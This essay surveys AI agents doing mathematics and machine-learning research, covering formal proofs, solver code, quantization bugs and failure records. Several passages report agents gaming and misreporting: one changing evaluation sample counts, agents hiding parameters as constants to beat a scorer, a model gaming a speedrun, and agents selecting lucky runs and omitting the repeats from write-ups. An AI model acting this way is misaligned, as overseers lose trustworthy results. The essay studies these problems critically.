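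The first difference in the Navier–Stokes work is in a lemma about solving a simple differential equation on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined). The paper's lemma bounds the size of the solution and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the given function F. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it is weaker.

The paper's version can be checked by splitting F into waves, each with a frequency k = (k₁, k₂). (This check is original.) The steps, ignoring constants, are:

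1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of its waves falls at least as fast as (1 + |k|)^(−m−4).
2. Solving the equation multiplies each wave by at most 1 + |k|, by an earlier bound in the paper.
3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most (1 + |k|)^m.

Together these give (1 + |k|)^(−3). In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite whenever the exponent is below −2, so m + 4 derivatives are enough. The written lemma therefore holds if the earlier bound does. The Lean proof loses a derivative because it uses a general-purpose lemma that requires slightly more than this case needs.

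The second, larger difference is in the proof that two solutions with the same data must be identical. Both versions bound a term involving the pressure. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The paper cites a known theorem about Riesz transforms, a family of integral operators. The Lean proof uses an easier special case of that theorem and compensates with an inequality that bounds a function by its derivative, which is why its bound also depends on steepness.

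These differences are unsurprising, because a model writes its Lean proof with the paper as a guide and revises it until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't reward following the original argument, and if that argument contains an error, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues also show ChatGPT replies that describe both passages as mistranslated. These add little, because the researchers had already stated their concern in the prompts and asked for discrepancies. Their own line-by-line comparison of paper and code is much better evidence. They also argue that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. That result concerns the worst possible texts, so it doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice.

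A reader who needs only the main theorem can rely on the Lean proof once a person has confirmed that its final statement is the intended one. Reusing a lemma from the paper in a new proof or a program requires checking that lemma separately. Authors could make this easier by listing the formal counterpart of each written lemma and marking the ones that differ.

### One sign error, three withdrawn manuscripts

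Much of the work in OpenAI's next large release had no such formal backing. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased internal model, reporting progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had attempted. Each lists OpenAI as its only author. Many came with Lean code, but according to Liu about half were unverified at release.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of OpenAI's release, quotes the company's notice that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Friedman objects that people nevertheless treated the problems as solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians had a chance to examine the solutions.

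OpenAI withdrew the first manuscripts within 24 hours of their release. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript. OpenAI also withdrew two others because they depended on the construction affected by that error. One of the three papers was about Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties, which are connected with the Hodge conjecture, a well-known open problem in geometry.

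OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper and revised fourteen more. The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and fixed an outdated citation, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. A company spokesperson welcomed review by mathematicians and said that OpenAI corrects errors promptly where it can and otherwise withdraws the paper. The spokesperson called this an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts.

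A group of professional mathematicians that campaigns to protect mathematics from AI called the release of more than 700 documents at once a display of power, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Part of its complaint is about who checks the work, since a model can produce manuscripts far faster than experts can read them.

Lean would have rejected the faulty argument if someone had formalised it step by step. A Lean proof of only the final theorem might not have exposed the error, because the model could have found a different, correct proof and left the written one unchanged, as with the polynomial.

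Formal proofs also make it easier to trace how far an error spreads. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem ultimately relies on, so a `sorry` in one lemma shows up in the list for every result built on it. With ordinary manuscripts, someone has to record which paper uses which construction. Without that record, the two dependent papers could have stayed online after the first was removed, and a reviewer who checked only the arguments in those two papers might have found nothing wrong.

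## From a checked theorem to code and experiments

A correct dual-tightening theorem guarantees only that certain combinations of values cannot beat the solution the solver already has. The program might still rule out the wrong combinations, or take longer to find them than it saves. The Berlin agent could answer those questions only by building the rule into Boscia and running it. (The small worked examples in this section are original.)

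### Dual tightening in the solver

The agent stored the conflicts in a graph. Each yes-or-no variable is a point, and a line between two points means that the two variables cannot both be 1. When the solver sets x₁ to 1, it can look up the variables connected to x₁ and set them to 0. This step, called constraint propagation, can determine further variables. If x₁ and x₂ conflict and another constraint requires x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1, then x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 0, which forces x₃ = 1.

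Two callbacks, functions that let users run their own code at fixed points in a program, connect the graph to Boscia. The first runs before the solver works on a node and uses the graph to tighten that node's bounds. The second runs after each node. At the root, the top of the tree, it derives the conflicts and saves the slopes. At later nodes, it checks whether the solver has found a better solution, because that lowers UB and shrinks the budget. For example, two variables with slopes 3 and 4 do not conflict when the budget is 8, but they do when it falls to 6. Boscia's own code needed only one change, a fix for an older bug in a data type.

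The agent chose to derive conflicts only at the root. Every other node covers part of the root's problem, so a conflict that holds at the root holds throughout the tree. Conflicts derived at a lower node can be tighter, but they hold only below that node. The agent tried these too, but early tests suggested that the extra work and numerical instability outweighed the potential gain. The drawback of using only the root is that its budget tends to be large, so few pairs of slopes exceed it.

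A correct proof cannot prevent mistakes in this code. For example, if the second callback compared the root's slopes with a budget from a later node, it could create false conflicts.

The agent then ran the solver with and without the new rule on 33 problems in six categories. The problems had between 12 and 300 variables, and each run had a limit of ten minutes. On most problems the number of nodes did not change. The largest reduction was 18.9%, from 127 nodes to 103, on a 48-variable problem.

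Zimmer and colleagues expected no gain on problems whose objective is a sum of separate one-variable terms, and they found none. A small example shows why a correct rule can be useless on such problems. Suppose two variables have slopes 3 and 4, the budget is 5, and there are no other constraints. The pair rule excludes setting both variables to 1. Once the solver sets x₁ to 1, the objective rises by at least 3, which leaves a budget of at most 2. The old one-variable rule then excludes x₂ = 1 anyway, because 4 is more than 2. The pair rule can help when changing x₁ also changes the slope of x₂.

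The new rule also adds work at each node, so fewer nodes may not make the solver faster. In the best case, the gain disappears if each node takes 23% longer, because 127/103 is about 1.23. On one sparse regression problem, the overhead was 26-fold.

### What agreement on 33 problems shows

The solver found the same optimal value with and without the new rule on all 33 problems, but this is weaker evidence that the code is correct than it sounds.

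If the graph contains no conflicts, both modes do the same work and have to agree. The node count stayed the same on most problems, so probably no more than 16 of them tested the new code. If those 16 were a random sample of the problems Boscia might meet, their agreement would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%, at 95% confidence, but they were not a random sample. A solver can also exclude valid solutions and still return the right optimum, as the example with the inverted bound showed.

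The best case, the 48-variable problem, needs the closest look because it has partition constraints, which typically divide the variables into groups and require exactly one variable in each group to be 1. Under such constraints, the inequality as the case report summarises it can be false. A drop in nodes could therefore mean that the solver searched more efficiently or that it threw away valid solutions. The unchanged optimum makes a harmful exclusion less likely on this problem, but it does not test the other conflicts in the graph.

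Testing the conflicts directly would be better. Twelve yes-or-no variables have only 4,096 combinations, so on the smallest problems a script could list every allowed solution that beats the incumbent and confirm that no conflict removes any of them. This would reveal a false conflict even if the optimum survived. Unlike the enumeration that the agent ran before writing the solver code, it would test the finished program on problems with real constraints. A separate solver could check the optimal values of larger problems, which would also catch a bug that affects both of Boscia's modes.

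### A bug that five passing tests missed

In the quantization project, the agent's formulas passed all five tests run before the benchmarks, and the verification record reads "No bugs found." Later, one version of the method produced a compressed Llama model with a perplexity of 437, which fell to 9.22 after the agent fixed a bug. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 9 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely words.

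The bug was in group quantization. GPTQ rounds a matrix of weights one column at a time, and after each column it adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the rounding error. In group quantization, several neighbouring columns share a scale, which sets the spacing between the values their weights can take. The agent's code computed all the scales in advance from the original weights, when it should have computed each group's scale from the adjusted weights.

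For example, suppose a group's original weights lie between −1 and 1, and the code picks 16 evenly spaced values in that range. Adjustments for earlier columns then push one weight up to 1.8. The nearest available value is 1, so the error is 0.8, and GPTQ passes it on to the next columns, which may push their weights out of range too. If the code had picked the 16 values after the adjustments, it could have spread them from −1 to 1.8, and no weight would have been more than 0.1 from the nearest one.

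The five tests covered the formulas for passing on errors and refining the weights. Those formulas were right, but the program computed one of their inputs at the wrong time. The test matrices, with 64 and 128 columns, may also have been too small. Zimmer and colleagues do not give the group size the agent used, but if it was 128, a common choice, neither matrix contained a second group. The faulty code would then have passed, because the original weights are correct for the first group, where no earlier column has changed them. A test with at least two groups and large rounding errors would have been much more likely to expose the mistake.

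The agent found the bug because one of the framework's rules requires it to investigate failures before giving up on a method. Without that rule, agents had tended to blame the method. In another case, an agent ran out of memory and concluded that its method "doesn't scale", but the code was building a large, unnecessary matrix. Once that was fixed, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline.

But this rule works only for results that look bad. A perplexity of 437 is obviously wrong, but if a bug had raised the perplexity from 9.22 to 9.6, the result could have passed for the method's true performance. A bug that makes a result look better is even less likely to prompt an investigation. Researchers can reduce this risk by rerunning the correctness tests whenever they add an option to the program, and by comparing the program with an established implementation on the same model.

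### Larger tests and fair baselines

The quantization project also shows why a promising result needs the later stages of testing. The agent compared seven orders for GPTQ to process the columns, first on single matrices and then on whole models from five families. At 4-bit precision, a better order reduced perplexity by 74% on Llama-3.1-8B but by only 0.1% on Gemma-2-9B. On the small model Qwen-1.5B, the reduction was 20%. If the agent had stopped after testing Qwen-1.5B, its measurement would have been correct, but it would not have known how little the result applied to other models.

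A benchmark result also depends on the baseline. In the project on training algorithms, the agent improved on the Muon method by about 5% in perplexity. Because it changed one thing at a time, it could see that about 3% came from its own idea, a way of normalising the updates. The other 2% came from weight decay, a standard technique that the reference code for Muon had left out. Against Muon with weight decay, the gain would have been about 3%. The best version also used more memory than Muon, but the agent found a variant that used no extra memory and still gained about 4.8%.

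It also helps to know how much improvement is possible. In the pruning project, the agent moved on from the flawed method to a simple correction of the weights that remain after pruning. It first used least squares to compute the improvement from the best possible correction. The simple correction took ten lines of code and achieved 92% of that improvement, so there was little point in looking for a more elaborate version.

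None of this helps if the agent can change the test, as one Berlin agent did with the number of evaluation samples, or exploit a gap in it. In *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), agents tried to build the smallest neural network that adds two 10-digit numbers. One agent designed a network with five parameters (adjustable numbers). In the next session, agents got the count down to one within minutes by rewriting the other four as constants in the program, which the scorer did not count. Under stricter counting, the network still had five. The agents mentioned the loophole when asked about risks for a reviewer.

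Another example is a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that the model Fable found real speed-ups but also gamed the test, sometimes unintentionally. People had to regrade much of Fable's work to separate the real speed-ups from the gaming.

Telling agents not to cheat is a weak defence. Ganesan found it more effective to hide part of the test from the agents, and to try the scoring program on both good and deliberately bad solutions before using it. But a hidden test cannot help if the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing.

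### A discovery that was already public

The Infinity Machine is a research system that Ganesan built around Anthropic's Claude models. In its autonomous mode, the only human input is a goal in plain text. One agent picks an open problem, looks up the best known result and writes a verifier, which is a program that scores solutions. A part of the software that no agent can edit runs the verifier on examples with known outcomes. A second agent then audits the task by looking up the best known result again and trying to construct invalid solutions that the verifier accepts. If the task passes the audit, other agents search for a better solution. An agent that has never seen the verifier then writes its own program to check the best one they find.

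For the first autonomous run, on 26 October 2026, the first agent chose a problem about codes. The task is to find as many 16-bit words as possible such that each word remains identifiable after losing any two bits. The agent cited a 215-word code from a 2026 paper as the record. The agent's verifier passed the tests on known examples.

The auditor rejected the task because its record was out of date. A public leaderboard already listed codes of 216 to 223 words, and the auditor downloaded the largest and confirmed it was valid. Without the audit, the system would have announced any code of 216 words as a new record. Checking the mathematics would not have caught this error, because the code would have been valid and the count correct.

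The first agent then changed the record to 223. Six searches found no code with 224 words, and the final report described the result as a tie. The run took 1 hour 42 minutes and cost $9.86.

The same checks missed a different kind of error in the second run. Here the goal was to sort 31 numbers with a fixed sequence of comparisons, using as few as possible. The record is 180. The agent that wrote the task entered the scoring range backwards:

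| Comparisons | Score as installed |
|---|---|
| 186 | 1.00 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.455 |
| 179 (would be a new record) | 0.364 |

The verifier counted comparisons correctly, and the tests on known examples checked only the counts. The auditor assumed that better solutions got higher scores. The agent that wrote the final report noticed a mismatch between two versions of the record's score but did not find the reason. If a search had produced a valid sequence of 179 comparisons, the system would have treated it as a step backwards and left it out of the report. No search did, so the mistake did not affect the outcome. Ganesan plans to add a check that, among known solutions, better ones get higher scores.

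### How agents report their experiments

Two larger studies examined how agents run experiments without guidance. Both concern machine learning research, where claims usually depend on noisy measurements, so they are more relevant to the benchmarks in a project like Boscia than to its theorem.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a method for further training a language model and beat a strong baseline with it. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recently published one that the agents had not seen, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). That method uses feedback such as error messages to show a model where its attempts went wrong, instead of giving each attempt only a single score.

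Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after comparing runs of similar duration and excluding gains that did not come from the method itself.

Some of those excluded gains came from luck. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If identical runs differ by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the new method does nothing. Sol did not mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures. Both agents also overstated how original their methods were. A reader could not have found these problems from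 the write-ups alone. One remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance, give the baseline the same number, and report all of them.

Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training did not fully match it either. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, but gave no source for the idea. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports more recent results on 45 AI research tasks with hidden tests. The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed on average 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score. That best score can be 100% accuracy, which people might not reach either, so the figure does not compare the model with human researchers.

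Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a less defined task. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to write a conference paper on each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

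The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, repairing crashed machines and supplying code to reproduce every result. The graders still gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. This may have made them stricter, but they also named specific faults.

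The main one was that the agents drew large conclusions from small tests. They dropped sensible ideas after trying them on small or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as findings. In the study of data in tables, an agent tried a few signals from inside the model that did not help, and concluded that no such signal would. The grader called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". A good method can fail a small test by chance. For instance, a method that beats the baseline on 60% of all datasets has a 46% chance of beating it on no more than three of six datasets chosen at random.

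Language models that reviewed the drafts had pointed out many of the same faults. The agents needed to run new experiments, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead. In one project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, they saw nearly all the same problems.

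Unlike Epoch AI, they found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data did not support them, and one caught a statistical error that had seemed to reverse its negative result. The difference may be due to the task, since Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a score and these agents were writing a paper. But the two studies also used different models and only a few runs, so the cause remains unclear.

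## Recording failed attempts and using them later

A note about a failed attempt can keep a later session from repeating it, but a note that is too broad can steer the agent away from a good idea. For example, "Dual tightening fails for coupled variables" would be too broad, because the inequality with the ordinary gap fails for some coupled problems, but Boscia's original theorem, which uses the masked gap, holds for all of them.

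### What a useful record contains

Zimmer and colleagues require the same kind of entry for a failure as for a success, with seven parts: the goal, the hypothesis, the method, the files changed, the results, an analysis and the next steps. An agent that fills these in properly records what it tried, under which conditions, and why it thinks the attempt failed. No part is specifically for what would justify another try, although the agent could put that under next steps.

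The Frank–Wolfe project shows why it is worth asking an agent to record failed attempts. The researchers pointed the agent to two earlier proofs, both for strongly convex sets. It started with the proof by Benjamin Grimmer and Ning Liu, which works in many dimensions. That proof uses an intersection of shifted balls, and the agent could not adapt this construction to ℓ_p balls with p > 2. It recorded the failure and turned to the other proof, for the disc, and that approach led to the theorem.

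Zimmer and colleagues write that the failure guided the change of approach by showing which parts of the first proof are hard to extend. But the agent had only two proofs to start from, and it would probably have tried the second anyway. The record may be more useful to someone who returns to the first proof, since a successful extension would still be a new result. Halbey and colleagues explain that Grimmer and Liu's result covers a broader class of algorithms than Frank–Wolfe, but only while there are fewer steps than dimensions.

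Neither paper prints the agent's entry. A useful one might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tried | Grimmer and Liu's construction extends to ℓ_p balls |
| Conditions | p > 2, many dimensions |
| Evidence | No way found to replace the intersection of shifted balls |
| Reason | Balls of a fixed radius are too curved |
| Status | Failed proof attempt; the claim may still be true |
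| Try again if | Someone finds flatter sets to intersect |

The reason given in the table is an original argument. For p = 3, the edge of the ℓ_p ball is very flat near the point (1, 0). At a height of 0.1 it has curved back by only about 0.0003, while a circle of radius 1 has curved back by 0.005. A circle of radius 15 would be flat enough there, but at a height of 0.01 the radius would have to be 150. No fixed radius works all the way to the point, so the same building blocks cannot produce this set. Recording this reason is more helpful than recording "found no counterpart", because it rules out one version of the idea and leaves the others open.

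The evidence field matters because agents can guess wrongly about why they failed. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), the model that writes the notes must support each supposed cause with later events in the log. For successful attempts, the model is also told to state when a lesson applies and when it does not, which is at least as important for notes about failures.

### Four kinds of failure

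In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026), a separate agent writes each record of a failed attempt from the code and logs, because the agent that failed may describe its attempt as a near miss. The separate agent must use fixed lists to classify, for example, whether the fault was in the implementation or the method, and whether the next agent should retry, change the method, narrow the claim or abandon the route.

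These choices depend on whether the failure was evidence against the claim itself or only against one way of proving it. Trying again to prove a disproved claim is pointless unless the statement changes, but a claim may still be true after a proof attempt fails.

An agent can waste a lot of work trying to prove false statements. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, a system in which an agent writes machine-checked proofs about cryptographic software. An early version completed its proofs by assuming eleven statements it had invented but not proved. When the team had the agent try to prove them, it proved none in 34 rounds. Ten of the eleven were false for some inputs. The agent then started afresh with corrected versions and proved all eleven for $45.

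When an agent reports that a statement is false, CryptoProver now accepts the report only if it includes a counterexample that a program can check. Otherwise, the system treats the statement as too hard for now and gives the next attempt a larger budget.

A software fault is weak evidence against the idea behind a program. In *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an agent looked for 13 points whose smallest triangle is as large as possible relative to the region they span. One program, which used an arrangement with threefold symmetry, crashed because it supplied nine bounds for ten parameters. The agent recorded the mismatch and kept the symmetric arrangement. The repaired program raised the best score from 0.883 to 0.894.

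In CryptoProver, a round cut short by the model provider's rate limit looked exactly like a genuine failure to find a proof. A failure record should therefore include how the run ended.

The last kind of failed attempt is a method that runs correctly but doesn't improve results. It might still help under other conditions, so the record has to include the conditions tested and, ideally, an explanation that predicts where else the method will fail.

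### Explaining why a method did not help

Nine of the 24 experiments in the quantization project had negative results. Zimmer and colleagues found these more informative than the positive ones because many had the same explanation. The new methods were meant to exploit correlations that GPTQ had already used up when it adjusted the remaining columns by least squares.

A small original example shows how that happens. Suppose two inputs to a layer have the values (2, 1) and (1, 1) on two samples of text. Rounding raises the first weight by 0.2, so the outputs are off by 0.4 and 0.2. Lowering the second weight by 0.3 reduces the errors to 0.1 and −0.1. Any further change to the second weight would increase the total squared error, so no other method of adjusting that weight can do better.

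A later agent can use this explanation to screen ideas before testing them on GPUs, by asking what information a new method would use that least squares does not. But Zimmer and colleagues do not describe a direct test of the explanation, such as switching off GPTQ's adjustment and rerunning the failed methods. If the explanation is right, some of those methods should then help.

In the dual-tightening project, the rule did not help on separable problems, as the theory predicted. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because a loose budget at the root kept the rule from helping on most of the 33 problems and could also explain this result. A better test would use separable problems with a tight budget, which would rule out that explanation.

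The 26-fold overhead, a different kind of negative result, occurred on a sparse regression problem with 150 yes-or-no variables that control which inputs the model may use. These form 11,175 pairs and 551,300 triples, so a solver that must go through a large share of them at every node will be slow. Zimmer and colleagues suggest better data structures and a cap on the number of conflicts the solver propagates, but do not report trying either.

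A cap would be safe because ignoring a valid conflict gives up some of the tightening but cannot exclude a solution. The overhead is a fault of the prototype, and it can't be called a limit of the method until someone has tried these fixes.

### Carrying failures from one session to the next

The Berlin agent rereads its report, to-do list and Git log at the start of each session, but Zimmer and colleagues warn that it may still retry failed approaches after the harness compresses a long session. They list better memory as future work.

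Xia, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Neurosymbolic Collaboration for Mathematical Discovery*, followed a project on Latin squares through about fifteen sessions over five days. A Latin square is an n×n grid in which each of n symbols appears once in every row and every column. The distance between two rows is found by counting how many columns apart each symbol's positions in the two rows are, then adding these counts over all symbols. In a perfectly balanced square, which is useful for laying out experiments, every pair of rows is at distance n(n+1)/3.

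The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, first looked for a formula that would generate balanced squares. It listed all 672 suitable permutations for n = 12 and searched them for algebraic structure. It analyzed sizes from 3 to 17 and found no usable pattern beyond n = 5. At n = 18, even the exhaustive search found nothing within an hour.

If n leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, n(n+1)/3 is not a whole number, so perfect balance is impossible. The researcher then asked instead how close to balance such a square can get.

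The agent found the answer in about an hour. For n = 13 there are 78 pairs of rows, and the ideal distance is 60⅔. Each distance is a whole number, so each pair must be off by at least ⅓, which gives a total imbalance of at least 26. But the best square the agent found had an imbalance of 69.3. The agent examined the distances, noticed that they were all even, and then proved that this is true of every Latin square.

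The even distances nearest to the average of 60⅔ are 60 and 62. If 52 pairs are at 60 and 26 are at 62, the distances have that average and the total imbalance is 52 × ⅔ + 26 × 4/3 = 69⅓. The general lower bound is 4n(n−1)/9, and the agent found squares that reach it for every such n up to 52.

The agent's memory consisted of a short project file, which it read at the start of every session, and longer files it could search by keyword. When the successful session began, the memory listed the algebraic constructions that had failed and why, with the instruction "do not retry". Xia and colleagues credit this note with keeping the agent on the new question. But they did not run the session without the note, and the researcher's change of question may have been enough on its own.

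The instruction was also broader than the evidence supported. Results for sizes up to 17 don't rule out a formula for larger sizes, and neither does a one-hour timeout at n = 18. The broad wording did no visible harm, and the agent later examined algebraic constructions again for the new problem.

Google's AI co-mathematician, a workspace in which several agents work on a problem with a mathematician, also keeps failed attempts. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI co-mathematician* that agents and users can use these to plan new work. The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on the open question of whether every finite group has a "just finite" presentation. A presentation describes a group by generators and the equations they satisfy, called relations. It is just finite if the group is finite but dropping any one relation makes the group infinite.

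An agent found two presentations that are not just finite and correctly noted that they did not settle the question, because the same group may have another presentation that is. For example, the two-element group has a presentation with one generator a and the relations a² = 1 and a⁴ = 1, which is not just finite because the second relation is redundant. The presentation with only a² = 1 is just finite. (This example is original.) Recording the two presentations as "counterexamples", without naming the claim they refuted, could have ended the project.

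The agent later wrote a proof that the answer is yes, but a reviewer agent found a gap, and the system marked the proof as incorrect. The system saved the proof and the objection as well as the verdict, so Lackenby could read both. He thought the strategy was very clever and realised that he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof with his correction.

Another early user, S. Rezchikov, valued reaching a dead end quickly, saying, "I could have easily spent a week dreaming about what was there". These are selected successes, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other mathematicians found the system less effective for their work.

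### Notes that agents ignore, and notes they trust too much

Telling agents not to retry a failed attempt does not always stop them. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes agents that tested 100 epochs of training (100 passes through the data) at least six times, although their instruction file warned that this causes overfitting and told them not to test it again. The agents justified the repeats by claiming that "this time the context is different".

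An agent sometimes has a good reason to repeat a rejected change. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) allows for this with a "repeated-bad rate", the share of proposals that repeat a rejected change without a new reason to expect it to work. But an agent can easily invent a reason. A stricter harness could compare each proposal with earlier failures and block any repeat until a script or a researcher has confirmed that the condition in the failure's "try again if" field holds.

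Agents can also take old failures too seriously. Sun and colleagues report that stale failure notes made fresh agents give up too early, but they don't say how often. For example, a note may correctly record that a proof failed because it needed a missing lemma. If another agent has since proved that lemma, the note could discourage agents from retrying a proof that may now work.

CryptoProver passes errors from earlier attempts to later ones. If an agent reported that a target was too complicated, the next attempt gets two extra rounds, 50% more time and an instruction to build the missing pieces first. The new agent therefore sees both the earlier failure and a reason its own attempt might go differently.

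A lesson can also be wrong from the start. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how such an error can remain after the original note is deleted. An agent follows a bad lesson, the log of its actions goes into memory, and the agent later derives the same lesson from that log. A related problem arose in the *VIVA LA VIDA* project, where the system turned a verifier's criticism of a faulty proof into a reusable lemma.

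One set of experiments compared agents that retrieved logs of past attempts with agents that retrieved only lessons drawn from them. The logs gave better results in seven of nine combinations of model and test. The tests involved simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science, so the result may not carry over to mathematics. But mathematical records can easily include the raw evidence as well as the lesson. If an agent keeps the script and the failing case with its note on why an attempt failed, a later agent can rerun them before deciding whether to believe the explanation.

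### Comparisons with and without failure records

Few experiments isolate the effect of recording failures, but *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) does so for an agent on simulated household tasks. The agent completed 96.3% of the tasks with its full memory, 86.8% without the corrections drawn from failures, and 83.8% without the notes on successes. An agent with no memory completed 61.2%. However, an agent in a household simulation can see directly whether it has put a cup in the right place, while the reason for a failed proof is much harder to establish.

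Wang's experiments used 38 scientific programming tasks, which are closer to research. The agent solved 12 on its first attempt and 12 on a fresh attempt without notes. Given one record of the earlier failure, it solved 14, but a difference of two tasks could easily be luck.

Wang also compared giving the agent a record distilled from three failed rounds with showing it its earlier code and errors. The agent solved 18 tasks with the record and 17 with the code and errors. But with the record it had four attempts instead of three, and the whole procedure for that condition used nearly twice as many tokens.

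One of the tasks shows how a record of failed attempts can help. The agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. In three attempts it trained variants of the same neural network, and every attempt ran out of time. The record described this shared problem and included a recommendation to use a least-squares formula, which needs no training. The next agent used the formula and passed.

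The largest difference appeared in three numerical studies of equations that couple a current to waves. The agent failed all three without records, passed one with records of successful methods, and passed all three with records of failures. In four further tests on a related system, agents without records failed every time, while agents with the old records passed two.

But some of these "negative" records also contained solutions. In one test, a steep front of water meets a solitary wave. An earlier session had tried the same kind of front, and its failure record included a viscosity of 0.05 that had worked. The agent adopted that value. This shows that a failure record should include a working alternative if there is one, but it does not show how much knowing what failed helped. One could measure that by removing the recommended values from the records and running the tests again.

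Yuan and colleagues tested memory more generally, without separating failures from successes. On nine design and optimisation problems, they scored each version of their agent relative to the best result that any version achieved:

| What the agent could use | Average score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short notes and selected log entries | 0.998 | $0.14 |
| Selected log entries, with notes erased each round | 0.979 | $0.14 |
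| Short notes without access to the log | 0.906 | $0.15 |
| The entire history at once | 0.949 | $0.32 |

Losing access to the log hurt the agent's results more than losing the notes. After 50 rounds of the project with the 13 points, the notes took up less than 2 kilobytes and the log took up about 460 kilobytes. The log let the agent return to a program from round 33 after 43 attempts had failed to beat it. In round 77, the agent combined that program with two new search techniques and set a new best score.

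None of these comparisons involved proving theorems. In mathematics, the evidence that failure records help comes from individual projects, such as those on Latin squares and the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which nobody reran without the records.

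## Measuring how reliable the workflow is

The Boscia project shows that checks can catch an inverted bound in an agent's theorem before any experiment runs, but one case cannot show how often this happens. Zimmer and colleagues do not count the errors their agent made across the six projects, so nobody can say what share the checks caught or how many remain in the reports.

### What case studies leave out

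Terence Tao pointed out in a 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the human help. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Nine solved problems would be much less impressive if the agent had tried 353 than if it had tried ten.

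Picking the best of several attempts has a similar effect. In February 2026 the First Proof project published ten research problems, which mathematicians had solved but not yet published, for anyone to try with AI. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, people selected the best of a few attempts for some of the problems the company answered. Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia twice. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that both runs answered the same six problems, and that experts judged four answers correct in one run and five in the other. Taking the better answer to each problem gives six correct out of six. But a researcher without those experts would have had twelve answers and no way of knowing which three were wrong.

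The people who assess a workflow are often the people who built it. The Berlin team wrote the rules, ran the agent and decided what counted as a caught error. Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026), in *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, used an agent to formalise an algorithm for the proof assistant Isabelle, and report that all their case studies succeeded "after a small number of human reviews". They had a human and an agent write separate proofs, and Isabelle checked both, so the result doesn't depend on the researchers' own opinion of the proofs. But the success was partly due to the reviewers, so measuring the agent's reliability would require counting the errors they found.

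One remedy is to bring in outsiders. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which presents another agent for mathematics, tested it on an open problem supplied by one of the developers and sent the solution to three external experts.

The Boscia project has no comparison run without checks. Without them, the agent might still have noticed the inverted bound while writing the solver, or a benchmark might have exposed it an hour later. Padhi reports that the worst setbacks in his work with Claude came when a check had been put off. This supports checking early, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison, because he would have no setback to remember when a postponed check turned out not to matter.

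### Five measures

| Measure | Calculation | What someone has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Errors detected ÷ errors present | Every error in the test set |
| False alarm rate | Correct items flagged ÷ correct items checked | Which items are correct |
| Escaped errors | Number of errors that pass every check | What a later, independent audit finds |
| Cost per accepted result | All spending ÷ accepted results | The cost of failed attempts too |
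| Human review time | Hours of review ÷ accepted results | Time spent on wrong answers too |

A catch rate means little without a false alarm rate, because a program that flags everything catches every error. Many studies report precision instead, the share of alarms that are real. Precision depends on how common errors are in the test set, so it can differ between two sets even if the checker behaves the same way on both.

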